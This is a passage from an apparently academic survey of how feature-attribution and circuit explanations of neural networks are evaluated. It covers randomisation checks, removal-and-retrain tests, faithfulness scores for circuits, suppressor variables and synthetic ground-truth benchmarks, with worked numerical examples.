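Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change when the model is randomised. They prove that a common measure of image similarity gives very low values for maps of pure noise, so a method that returned random static would get one of the best scores. Noisy-looking gradient maps also benefit. Running the method again on the same network would detect random static, because it changes every time, but it would not detect the inflated scores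 of gradient maps, which can look like noise and still be exactly repeatable.

Binder and colleagues also show that randomising from the output downwards preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, whatever weights the upper layers have. An accurate map should give the lake no weight before or after randomisation, but it will score worse in the check for staying the same. In networks with connections that skip over layers, even the outputs remained correlated with the originals after a layer was randomised. When Binder and colleagues hid parts of the image and measured the change in output, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of its ranking in the randomisation check.

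The point about lower layers applies only while some layers keep their trained weights. It does not explain why Adebayo and colleagues saw almost no change in Guided Backpropagation when every layer was random, although the choice of task might explain it. Randomising the whole network is therefore a fairer test than stopping partway. Investigators should also keep the signs of the scores where the signs are meaningful. Binder and colleagues cite a later finding that Integrated Gradients passes the check when the comparison uses signed scores. This finding agrees with the rank correlations in the original experiment.

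Researchers still use the check on new methods and sometimes conclude too much when a method passes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its saliency maps changed considerably after randomisation, and presents this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The change shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they are correct.

For example, suppose a model returns 2A + B. The correct slopes are 2 for A and 1 for B, but a faulty method swaps them and reports 1 for A and 2 for B. If an investigator replaces the weights with random values of −0.5 and 0.3, the faulty method reports 0.3 for A and −0.5 for B. Its scores change just as much as the correct ones, so it also passes the check. The investigator could find the fault by raising A by one unit in the original model, because the output would rise by 2 instead of the reported 1.

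## Removing features or components and measuring the change

Raising A by one unit tests an explanation against the model itself, because the explanation implies how much the output should change. Most evaluations of feature attribution use a cruder version of this test, in which researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Researchers test circuits similarly, by disabling components inside the network. Both tests have to replace the missing part with something, and the choice of replacement can affect the result as much as the explanation does.

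### Three removal scores

Let s(x) be the score a model gives its predicted answer for the input x, such as the probability that a film review is favourable. Suppose an explanation selects a set of features, R, as the reasons for the prediction. In 2020 DeYoung and colleagues introduced two ways to score such a selection:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except R)

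A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected features support the prediction almost as well as the whole input does. A high comprehensiveness score is also good because it means the prediction weakens without those features.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the numbers in a feature attribution. The investigator makes many changes I to the input and compares the predicted effect of each with the real one:

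infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here φ is the list of attribution scores, and φ·I is the sum of each score times the change in its feature. If each change removes whole words, φ·I is the sum of the removed words' scores. Lower infidelity means a better explanation by this measure.

These scores can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an input has three words, a, b and c, and the model outputs s(abc) = 0.9 for the full input and s(a) = 0.9, s(b) = 0.5, s(ac) = 0.6 and s(bc) = 0.9 for parts of it.

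| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| {b} | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

Sufficiency favours {a} because a alone earns the full score. Comprehensiveness favours {b} because a and c do not make up for the loss of b, whereas b and c do make up for the loss of a.

Infidelity depends on which removals the investigator tries. If she removes only a in one test and only b in another, scores of 0 for a and 0.3 for b fit both results exactly. If she also removes a and c together, and b and c together, no set of scores fits all four results, so the best attribution depends on how often she tries each removal.

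Rankings can conflict even without a feature like c, which lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 when added to a. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* constructs a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the score, along with three attributions for one of its predictions. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first.

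### Inputs unlike any in the training data

A model needs some value in every position of its input, so an evaluator who removes a feature has to fill the gap, for example by painting pixels grey or by deleting a word and closing up the sentence. The altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because the removed feature mattered.

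*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical imaging example in which masking unimportant regions of a scan pushed a classifier towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. A comprehensiveness test would therefore count those regions as evidence of a tumour.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy an image classifier can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information the task required, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

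### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They run an attribution method on every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. If the method found the important pixels, the new network should be less accurate than one trained on images with random pixels replaced. The test takes a lot of computing. For 18 methods and three collections of images, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

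Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random selection, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random selection. SmoothGrad-Squared computes attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image and averages their squares, while VarGrad takes their variance across such copies.

Deleting a feature from a fixed model's input tests how much that model depends on it, but ROAR retrains the model after the deletion, so it tests whether the removed features held information about the label that the rest of the input lacks. If two features are identical and the model uses only one, an accurate attribution gives that feature all the credit. When ROAR removes it, the new model learns to use the copy and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the attribution explained.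 They remove features at several levels partly so that accuracy will eventually drop, once every copy is gone.

Hooker and colleagues demonstrate how far the two measurements can diverge. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The fixed model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR.

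However, all 16 features shared a source of noise, so a linear model can use the uninformative features as suppressor variables to cancel the noise in the others. The fixed model probably depended on them. If so, its fall in accuracy was a correct result about the model, while ROAR gave a correct result about the data.

### Information that survives removal

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the poor performance of familiar methods under ROAR to negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so it leaves those with strongly negative scores in place, even though they can be highly informative about the label.

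Suppose a patch of fur raises a network's raw score for "husky" by 1 and for "wolf" by 2. The network converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the patch lowers the probability of "husky" and gets a negative attribution, even though it shows part of the dog. A retrained network can still learn to recognise huskies from the patch.

One remedy is to remove the features whose scores are furthest from zero, whatever their sign. Cai and colleagues did this with Integrated Gradients, which had looked worse than random. After they removed 90% of the features and retrained the model, its accuracy was 6% lower than after random removal, so the method now looked better than random.

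Another remedy is to retrain the model on only the highest-scoring features. This tests whether those features are informative, and does not require the method to have found every informative feature. To save time, Cai and colleagues also suggest adjusting only the network's final layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining on the kept features, and it keeps the test closer to the original model because the other layers do not change.

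A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed regions. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the label is whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. The new network can then infer the label from which side is blank, so its accuracy does not fall and the good attribution gets a bad score.

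Rong and colleagues checked whether this happens with real images by training a network on the masks alone, which show where the removed pixels were but none of the picture. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. They express the problem as an identity, in which I(A; B) is the amount of information that A and B share and a vertical bar means "given":

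I(image; label) = I(image; label | mask) + I(mask; label) − I(mask; label | image)

The quantity on the left determines how accurate a retrained network can be. An evaluator wants to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The other two terms cancel if the mask is hard to work out from the altered image. If the gaps are filled with one flat colour, the mask is visible, so the last term is zero and the leaked information counts in full.

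Leaked information raises accuracy whichever pixels the evaluator removes. This makes an attribution look worse if she removes the most important pixels first, and better if she removes the least important first. Rong and colleagues compared four versions of Integrated Gradients using both orders, and the same version came last in one and first in the other. Tests that keep the top features can also reward a method whose masks reveal the label.

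### Filling the gaps more carefully

Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal neighbours 1/12 each, and adds a little noise. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together.

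With this filling, the two removal orders ranked eight attribution methods more similarly, and the rank correlation rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining, so the test again evaluates the original model. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. The agreement shows that ROAD is more consistent than ROAR, but it doesn't show that ROAD's rankings are correct.

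Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring an attribution map can improve its ROAR and ROAD scores without adding any information about the model, since blurring uses only the map. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, although some of the improvements were small.

This is probably because blurring gathers scattered pixels into solid patches, and removing solid patches destroys more of the picture's information. In a test on bird photographs that chose what to remove at random, without using the model, accuracy after retraining was 71% when half the pixels were removed individually and 28% when a single rectangle of the same area was removed.

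Song and colleagues also prove that a method can improve its ROAR score by discarding all information about the model. Suppose the label equals the first of two independent yes-or-no features, but a badly trained model relies on the second. An accurate attribution ranks the second feature highest. After ROAR removes it, a new model can still predict the label perfectly from the first. A method that always ranks the first feature highest, whatever the model does, gets the best possible score because a new model trained without that feature does no better than guessing.

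Better ways of filling the gaps also have limits. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared several fill methods for images and found that those that removed more information also made the images unfamiliar to the model sooner. Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content, did not resolve this trade-off. Realistic content may restore what the evaluator wanted to remove. The same paper notes a bias in tests that start from a blank or blurred image and add the top features back. Because the starting image is unfamiliar to the model, these tests favour whichever attribution makes the image look normal in the fewest steps.

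### Searching for a high score

If removal scores measure the quality of an explanation, a researcher could skip LIME and SHAP and search directly for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this for sentences from film reviews. They used versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that average over every possible number of words, so that a ranking of L words gets a single score:

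comprehensiveness = average, for k from 0 to L, of s(x) − s(x without its top k words)

The search tries each word in first place and keeps the best 100 partial rankings. It then tries each remaining word in second place, again keeps the best 100, and continues until it has ranked every word.

| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.578 |
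| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 |
| Random ranking | 0.006 |

A faster version that kept only one partial ranking still scored 0.697, and took 0.38 seconds per sentence compared with 4.75 for LIME.

Zhou and Shah found little sign that the search exploits the formula without finding what matters to the model. Removing words in the search's order reversed the model's decision after 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME, although the search was not optimized for this measure. Adding noise to the rankings lowered the search's scores only slightly faster than those of other methods. When Zhou and Shah trained models on data with planted words that determined the label, the search recovered those words about as well as LIME and SHAP did. Like every other method, it did poorly when the planted signal consisted of swapped words, such as "a" for "the".

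Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts these scores as the measure of quality has no reason to use any method except one that maximises them directly. Their result can also be a reason not to accept the scores, because a high score from a method designed to maximise it shows little more than that the search worked. For example, one common score compares a ranking of words with the change in output when each word is removed alone. A method that ranks words by that change scores a perfect 1.0. On another score, random rankings beat every real method, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in the score. A more independent test has to use information that was unavailable to the explanation method, such as which words the researchers planted.

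### Selections that give away the answer

The choice of which features to highlight can also reveal the label, even when the features themselves do not. For example, if every review starts with "The film", a method could highlight "The" in favourable reviews and "film" in hostile ones. A model trained on the highlighted words would then predict the label perfectly, although neither word by itself indicates the reviewer's opinion.

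*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines a method as leaking the label if, given the values of the selected features, also knowing that the method selected them changes the probability of the label. In the example, seeing "The" doesn't change the probability, but knowing that the method chose "The" raises it to 1.

A milder form of leakage occurs when a method explains only the predicted class. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "tedious", and the model gives it a 60% chance of being favourable. The explanation for "favourable" selects only "superb", which the model rates 95% favourable on its own. The sufficiency score is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35. Lower is better, so the explanation beats the entire review, which would score zero. Someone who saw only the explanation would think the model was much surer than it was.

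*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that methods tied to the predicted class can exaggerate in this way. It also proves that when a method does not depend on the class, its top features can never predict the label better than the full input. An evaluator should therefore suspect a leak if the selected features outperform the full input by more than chance would explain.

### Disabling parts of a network

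Investigators can run the same tests on a network's components. If they disable a circuit and leave everything else running, the drop in performance is analogous to comprehensiveness. If they keep the circuit and replace the signals from everything else, the result is closer to sufficiency, and researchers call it the circuit's faithfulness.

A disabled component must still pass some value to the components that depend on it. Zero replacement sends zeros, mean replacement sends the component's average activation over many prompts, and resampling sends its activation from another prompt, called the donor, as activation patching does. Zeros may be far from anything the component normally produces, while a donor's activation is at least realistic for the donor's prompt.

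Disabling one component can also cause others to compensate, as the backup components in GPT-2 do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the "hydra effect", a term it takes from McGrath and colleagues. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a second head, normally silent, adds 2 when the first is disabled. Disabling the first head then lowers the score by only 1. If an investigator also holds the second head at its normal value of zero, the score falls by the full 3. The fall of 1 measures what the model would lose without the first head, and the fall of 3 measures what that head contributes in normal use.

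The opposite mistake is also possible, because an intervention can have a strong effect at a place that plays no part in the original behaviour. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that replacing part of an activation can change the output through a pathway that is dormant in normal use.

### Interchange interventions

A more demanding test checks whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose the input is two pairs of coloured shapes, and the network should answer "yes" if the two shapes share a colour in both pairs or in neither. A researcher proposes that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. She claims that certain activations hold the result for the first pair.

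To test this with an interchange intervention, she runs the network on red, red, blue, blue, where both pairs match and the answer is "yes". She then copies in the activations she is testing from a run on red, green, blue, blue, where the first pair does not match. If her algorithm is right, the network should now answer "no", as though only the second pair matched. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

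The hypothesised value may not be stored in particular neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map, a function that converts activations into the algorithm's variables and back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be any function, any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network under mild conditions.

This is possible because, as long as a layer's activations still determine the input, a flexible enough map can recover the colours from them and compute whether the first pair matches. When the researcher swaps that value, the map can produce new activations that lead the network to the required answer. Sutter and colleagues achieved near-perfect accuracy on networks with random weights, both for a matching task of this kind and for completing a sentence with the right name.

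They accept that one could call their proof a case of overfitting. But the maps they trained also worked on unseen test data, so ordinary held-out testing would not expose the problem. They advise allowing only linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network represents the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. An accuracy of, say, 98% with a linear map is evidence for the algorithm only if the linear assumption is sound and the same procedure does clearly worse on random networks.

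### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers use faithfulness scores both to test circuits and to choose between them, so it matters whether the better circuit scores higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigates this. Replacing every signal outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, an effect the paper calls "context distortion". Geng, Zhang and colleagues suspected that a circuit could get a high score because it works well with the altered inputs, not because it matches the original model.

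The study covered four language-model tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits, including the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Another task, Greater-Than, gives the model a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" and requires it to continue with a number above 32. The study also included ten small models with known algorithms from the InterpBench benchmark.

Each circuit S received two scores. The faithfulness score, F, compares probabilities on 100 validation prompts:

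F(S) = − average of KL(intact model's probabilities, circuit's probabilities)

KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ, so a higher F is better. The behaviour score, Q, uses 100 other prompts:

Q(S) = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model

For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers that satisfy the rule. Geng and colleagues always calculated Q with resampling, using three donors for each prompt, but calculated F separately with resampling, mean replacement and zero replacement. They compared only circuits of equal size, and counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the lower Q had the higher F.

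#### Edited and discovered circuits

The first experiment avoided search methods by using candidates made from the known circuits, with one component, or up to 75% of the components, swapped for others from elsewhere in the network. With resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of candidate pairs on the four language-model tasks.

Changing the replacement could make misranking much more common. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, which is slightly worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher F had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average. But zeros did better than mean replacement when Geng and colleagues compared the published name-completion circuit with edited versions. There, F misranked 3.9% of pairs with zeros and 33.9% with mean replacement.

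They then ran four automated search methods 30 times on each task. ACDC removes connections and checks the effect. EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients, EAP-IG uses integrated gradients instead, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table covers pairs of circuits that the same method found for the four language-model tasks. It gives the share of pairs that were misranked and the average loss in Q within the misranked pairs, in percentage points.

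| Search method | Misranked with resampling | Average loss in Q | Misranked with means | Misranked with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With resampling, F ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Changing the formula for F made little difference. Two scores based on the gap between right and wrong answers misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence when Geng and colleagues pooled the four methods.

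The losses with resampling were small, though. Q is calculated from 100 prompts with three donors each, so for tasks with one answer per prompt, a difference of one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference when they counted misranked pairs, and some of the reversals may be due to chance. The large losses with zero replacement are much less likely to be due to chance.

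#### Restoring the original signals

To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in Q by at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both the validation and held-out prompts.

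They reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred with resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough. Evidently, a realistic activation from another prompt can still be wrong for the circuit that receives it.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to these misrankings. It does not show that they caused 96% of all misrankings, because Geng and colleagues chose persistent cases and had many attempts at each. They acknowledge that restoring signals can also give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, so they offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not a better score. A useful control would be to restore signals in the same way for correctly ranked pairs and count how often the ranking becomes wrong.

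#### Is held-out behaviour the right standard?

In these results, "worse" means a lower Q, so the findings depend on whether Q is a good standard. Some evidence suggests that it is. The InterpBench circuits, which are known to be correct, scored between 97.3% and 100%, and the published name-completion circuit scored 99%. Replacing 20% of that circuit's connections cut its average score to 66%, and replacing half cut it to 53%. But the published circuit for a fourth task, completing the documentation of a computer program, scored only 34%, and three of the four search methods found circuits that scored higher on average. On that task, either the published circuit is incomplete or Q is a poor measure of it.

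Q also doesn't account for how confident the model is. Suppose the intact model gives "Bob" a probability of 0.51 and "Alice" 0.49. A first circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and a second gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The second circuit scores better on Q because it gives the same answer as the model. The first scores much better on F because its KL divergence is about 0.001, while the second's is about 0.49. Many people would also rank the first circuit higher.

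Geng and colleagues recognise that a small change near a tie can flip an answer. Such flips may explain some of the misrankings with resampling, but they cannot explain the jump on Greater-Than, where only the replacement changed and the circuits, their Q scores and the formula for F all stayed the same.

Finally, Q is itself subject to context distortion, because it comes from circuits whose surroundings are also full of donor signals. A circuit can also match every answer without containing the mechanism that the intact model uses. Geng and colleagues therefore claim only that F can fail to pick the circuit that better reproduces the model's behaviour. This is reason enough for someone choosing between two circuits to score both with more than one kind of replacement, and to distrust a preference that changes with the kind used. If a circuit works only while a particular outside component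 sends its normal signal, the explanation should name that component too.

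## Testing against cases where the right answer is known

Geng and colleagues could check their behaviour score on the InterpBench models because the builders of those models had chosen each one's circuit in advance. Most models have no known right answer to check against. To create one, researchers can ask people to mark the right answer, generate the training data themselves, or build a mechanism into the model. Each method supports a different kind of claim.

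| Source of ground truth | What researchers know in advance | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Which parts of the input people find relevant | The explanation is plausible | Whether the model uses those parts |
| Known data-generating process | Which features carry information about the label | The explanation is right about the data | Whether this particular model uses those features |
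| Built-in mechanism | How the model produces its output | The explanation is right about this model | Whether the method works on ordinary models |

### Human annotation

Annotators mark the part of each input that they think justifies the label, such as the words that make a review hostile or the tissue that shows a tumour. An evaluator then measures how much an explanation's top features overlap with the marks. The overlap depends on the model as well as on the explanation.

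Suppose annotators mark the dog in photographs of huskies on snow, and an explanation highlights the snow. Its score for overlap with the annotations will be low whether the model relies on the snow, which would make the explanation right, or on the dog, which would make it wrong. A high score is just as ambiguous, because a method that outlines the most prominent object will highlight the dog even if the model relies on the snow.

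Leaving out cases the model got wrong, as Rawal and colleagues did with Indian court appeals, does not solve this problem, because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. The evaluator has to test the model separately, for instance by showing it a husky on a beach and checking whether it still recognises the dog.

Annotators also make mistakes. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, point out that a model may use a real statistical pattern that nobody has noticed yet, and that experts may believe in patterns that do not exist. Experts who judge an explanation afterwards may also adopt its errors and then rate it as correct because it agrees with what they now believe.

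### A feature that helps without being informative

Researchers who generate the data know which features are related to the label, so they do not need annotators. But they still have to decide whether a good explanation should credit only those features. Haufe and colleagues show why this matters with an example that has two features, X1 and X2, and a target, Y. X2 is independent of Y, and

X1 = Y − X2

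The best linear model returns X1 + X2, which always equals Y. If Y is 3, then X1 is 1 when X2 is 2 and −2 when X2 is 5, and the output is 3 in both cases. In the data, the output is therefore independent of X2. Yet the model's gradient with respect to X2 is 1, so raising X2 from 2 to 3 while holding X1 at 1 raises the output from 3 to 4.

X2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model can use age to detect unusual readings. In photographs, the background may show how bright the scene is and help a model correct for the lighting on an object.

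The following scores are for Y = 3 and X2 = 2, assuming Y and X2 are normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance.

| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 1 | 2 |
| Observational Shapley value | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The interventional Shapley value gives the suppressor, X2, twice as much credit as the informative feature, X1. The observational version, which accounts for correlations in the data, still gives X2 a credit of 1.25, the average of what it adds when learned first and when learned second. Learning X2 first leaves the expected output at 0, so it adds nothing. Learning that X1 is 1 raises the expected output to only 0.5, and then learning X2 raises it to 3, so X2 adds 2.5.

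The Pattern method, which Haufe and others introduced in 2014, measures how much each feature changes on average when the output changes by one unit. X2 does not vary with the output, so it scores zero. Haufe and colleagues report that gradient-based methods, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all assign importance to suppressors. For Shapley values, this may depend on how the method fills in unknown features.

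A suppressor can even receive more weight than the informative feature in a simple linear model. Suppose a second model has two features, one containing the label plus noise and the other only noise. If the two noises have a correlation of 0.8 and the first noise has twice the spread of the second, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −1.6. The model is transparent in the usual sense because anyone can read its weights, but a reader who took a large weight to mean a large association with the label would be wrong.

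#### Is it an error to credit X2?

Haufe and colleagues argue that it is, because of how people use explanations. A doctor who sees a high score for age may reject a sound model because she knows that age is unrelated to the disease. A scientist may waste time looking for a link between them. An auditor who sees a high score for gender may conclude that a model favours one gender, when the model may only be removing variation due to gender from another feature. People also can't use the score to decide what to change. In the example, X2 affects X1, so a real change in X2 would also change X1. The two changes would cancel in the model's output, and Y would not change either.

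The reply is that the model computes X1 + X2, which depends on X2. A score of zero for X2 would imply that X2 doesn't affect the output. But if X2 comes from a sensor that fails and reports 0, the output falls from 3 to 1, although Y is still 3. An engineer responsible for the system needs to know about that dependence.

The two sides are making different claims. It is false that X2 is associated with the target, but true that the model's output responds to X2 when X1 stays fixed. Haufe and colleagues doubt that the second claim helps anyone understand the model, because changing X2 alone breaks the process that produced the data. The faulty sensor example shows that this objection goes too far, since equipment failures and data errors break such processes in practice. The objection is much stronger against the common habit of presenting an attribution as a list of risk factors. Haufe and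 colleagues ask researchers to define what an explanation should establish before designing a method, which would prevent much of this confusion.

Removal tests cannot settle the dispute because they measure only how much the model depends on a feature or how much useful information is lost without it. If an evaluator replaces X2 with its average of 0, the output becomes 1 instead of 3. If she retrains the model without X2, the best prediction is half of X1, or 0.5. Accuracy falls either way, so a method that credits X2 gets a good score. That score is evidence that X2 helps the model predict, but treating it as evidence that X2 is related to Y is a claim mismatch.

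### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested attribution methods on images where they knew which pixels were related to the label. Each image was 64 by 64 pixels and contained one or both of two tetrominoes, shapes made from four square blocks. One was shaped like a T and the other like an L. There were four tasks:

- In the linear task, the model had to tell a T near the top left from an L near the bottom right, with the shape added to the background.
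- The multiplicative task was the same, except that the shape multiplied the background's values.
- In the rigid-body task, the T or L could appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appeared in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background. The label depended on whether they matched.

Each task had three backgrounds: independent random noise, smoothed noise and grey photographs. Smoothing makes nearby pixels similar, so a pixel beside a tetromino carries information about the noise behind the tetromino and can act as a suppressor. Each combination of task and background had 40,000 images. Clark and colleagues trained linear models, simple neural networks and convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and kept settings that gave an average accuracy of about 80% or more.

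The researchers applied 16 attribution methods and scored them in several ways. One score is the share of total importance that falls on the tetromino pixels, so an explanation that places 7 of its 10 units of importance there scores 0.7. This score does not penalize an explanation for leaving out some of the tetromino, because a model may need only part of the shape. A second score measures how far the importance would have to move to match the correct region.

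Four baselines did not use the model: random scores, the image itself and two edge detectors. The attribution methods often did not do significantly better than these baselines. With smoothed backgrounds, one of the edge detectors, the Laplace filter, beat nearly all the attribution methods on the rigid-body and XOR tasks. Most methods also did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, as Clark and colleagues had expected if the methods were assigning importance to suppressors. No method was best throughout, and models with similar accuracy could receive very different explanations.

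The rigid-body result is less damaging than it sounds. Clark and colleagues had to make the shapes stand out strongly so that the models could learn the task, which also made the shapes easy for an edge detector to find. More importantly, a low score shows only that an explanation highlights pixels unrelated to the label. If a network used the pixels beside the tetromino to cancel noise, an explanation that highlighted them would describe the network correctly.

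The XOR task also shows that association with the label is a difficult criterion to use. Each shape is equally likely to be light or dark whatever the label, so it predicts the label only in combination with the other shape. X2 in the earlier example is also useful only in combination with another feature. Measuring association with the label, alone or in combination, therefore does not distinguish a suppressor such as X2 from an XOR shape. Clark and colleagues can distinguish them because, unlike a scientist working with medical records, they know how their data were made. They count a feature as important if its link to the label was part of the design.

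#### Attempts to remove suppressors

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea behind Pattern to more complicated models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear surrogate around one input, as LIME does, then converts the surrogate's weights into a description of how the features vary with its output. PatternLocal consistently beat other methods on the XAI-TRIS images and assigned less importance to irrelevant pixels. The comparison involved extensive tuning on the benchmark, so it is less clear how well the method would do on real photographs, which have no known correct explanation to tune against.

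*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines another remedy, whitening, on the same kind of images. Whitening transforms the features so that they are no longer correlated, but this does not always remove a suppressor's credit completely. In the two-feature example, one standard form of whitening changes the weights from 1 and 1 to about 0.89 and 0.45, because each transformed feature is a mixture of the original two.

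### Using synthetic data to measure the model

Synthetic data can also help researchers find out what a model uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the correct explanation as what influences the model's prediction, even if the model has learned the wrong relationship. They build on FunnyBirds, a 2023 set of artificial bird pictures assembled from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The true importance of a part is the change in the model's output when it disappears:

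importance = output for the whole bird − output without the part

The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a picture of a bird without wings resembles the training data. This avoids the main weakness of ordinary removal tests. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to bird silhouettes, to time series that trace a silhouette's outline, and to tables with three numerical features. They compared the output of nine explanation methods with the measured importance. The table gives the average overlap for five of them, where 1 is a perfect match and a dash means they did not run the method on that type of data. RISE hides random parts of the input and averages the results.

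| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |

The gradient's success on tables was almost guaranteed. Each feature could take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measured its importance by lowering it one step. For such a small change, the result is nearly proportional to the gradient. Integrated Gradients measures the change from a baseline of zero, so it scored lower partly because it measures something different. KernelSHAP used only 25 samples on silhouettes and tables, compared with 1,500 for LIME, and sampling error may have lowered its score, particularly on the silhouettes.

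The ranking also depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest overlap on silhouettes but scored 0.93 on a measure of how well it separated relevant areas from others, while the gradient scored 0.50, the same as chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that first dividing the picture into regions helped LIME ignore the background, but that it still did not credit the right parts of the bird.

Removing one part at a time has the same weakness here as in the A OR B network. If the model can recognise a bird from either its beak or its wings, both receive a true importance of zero.

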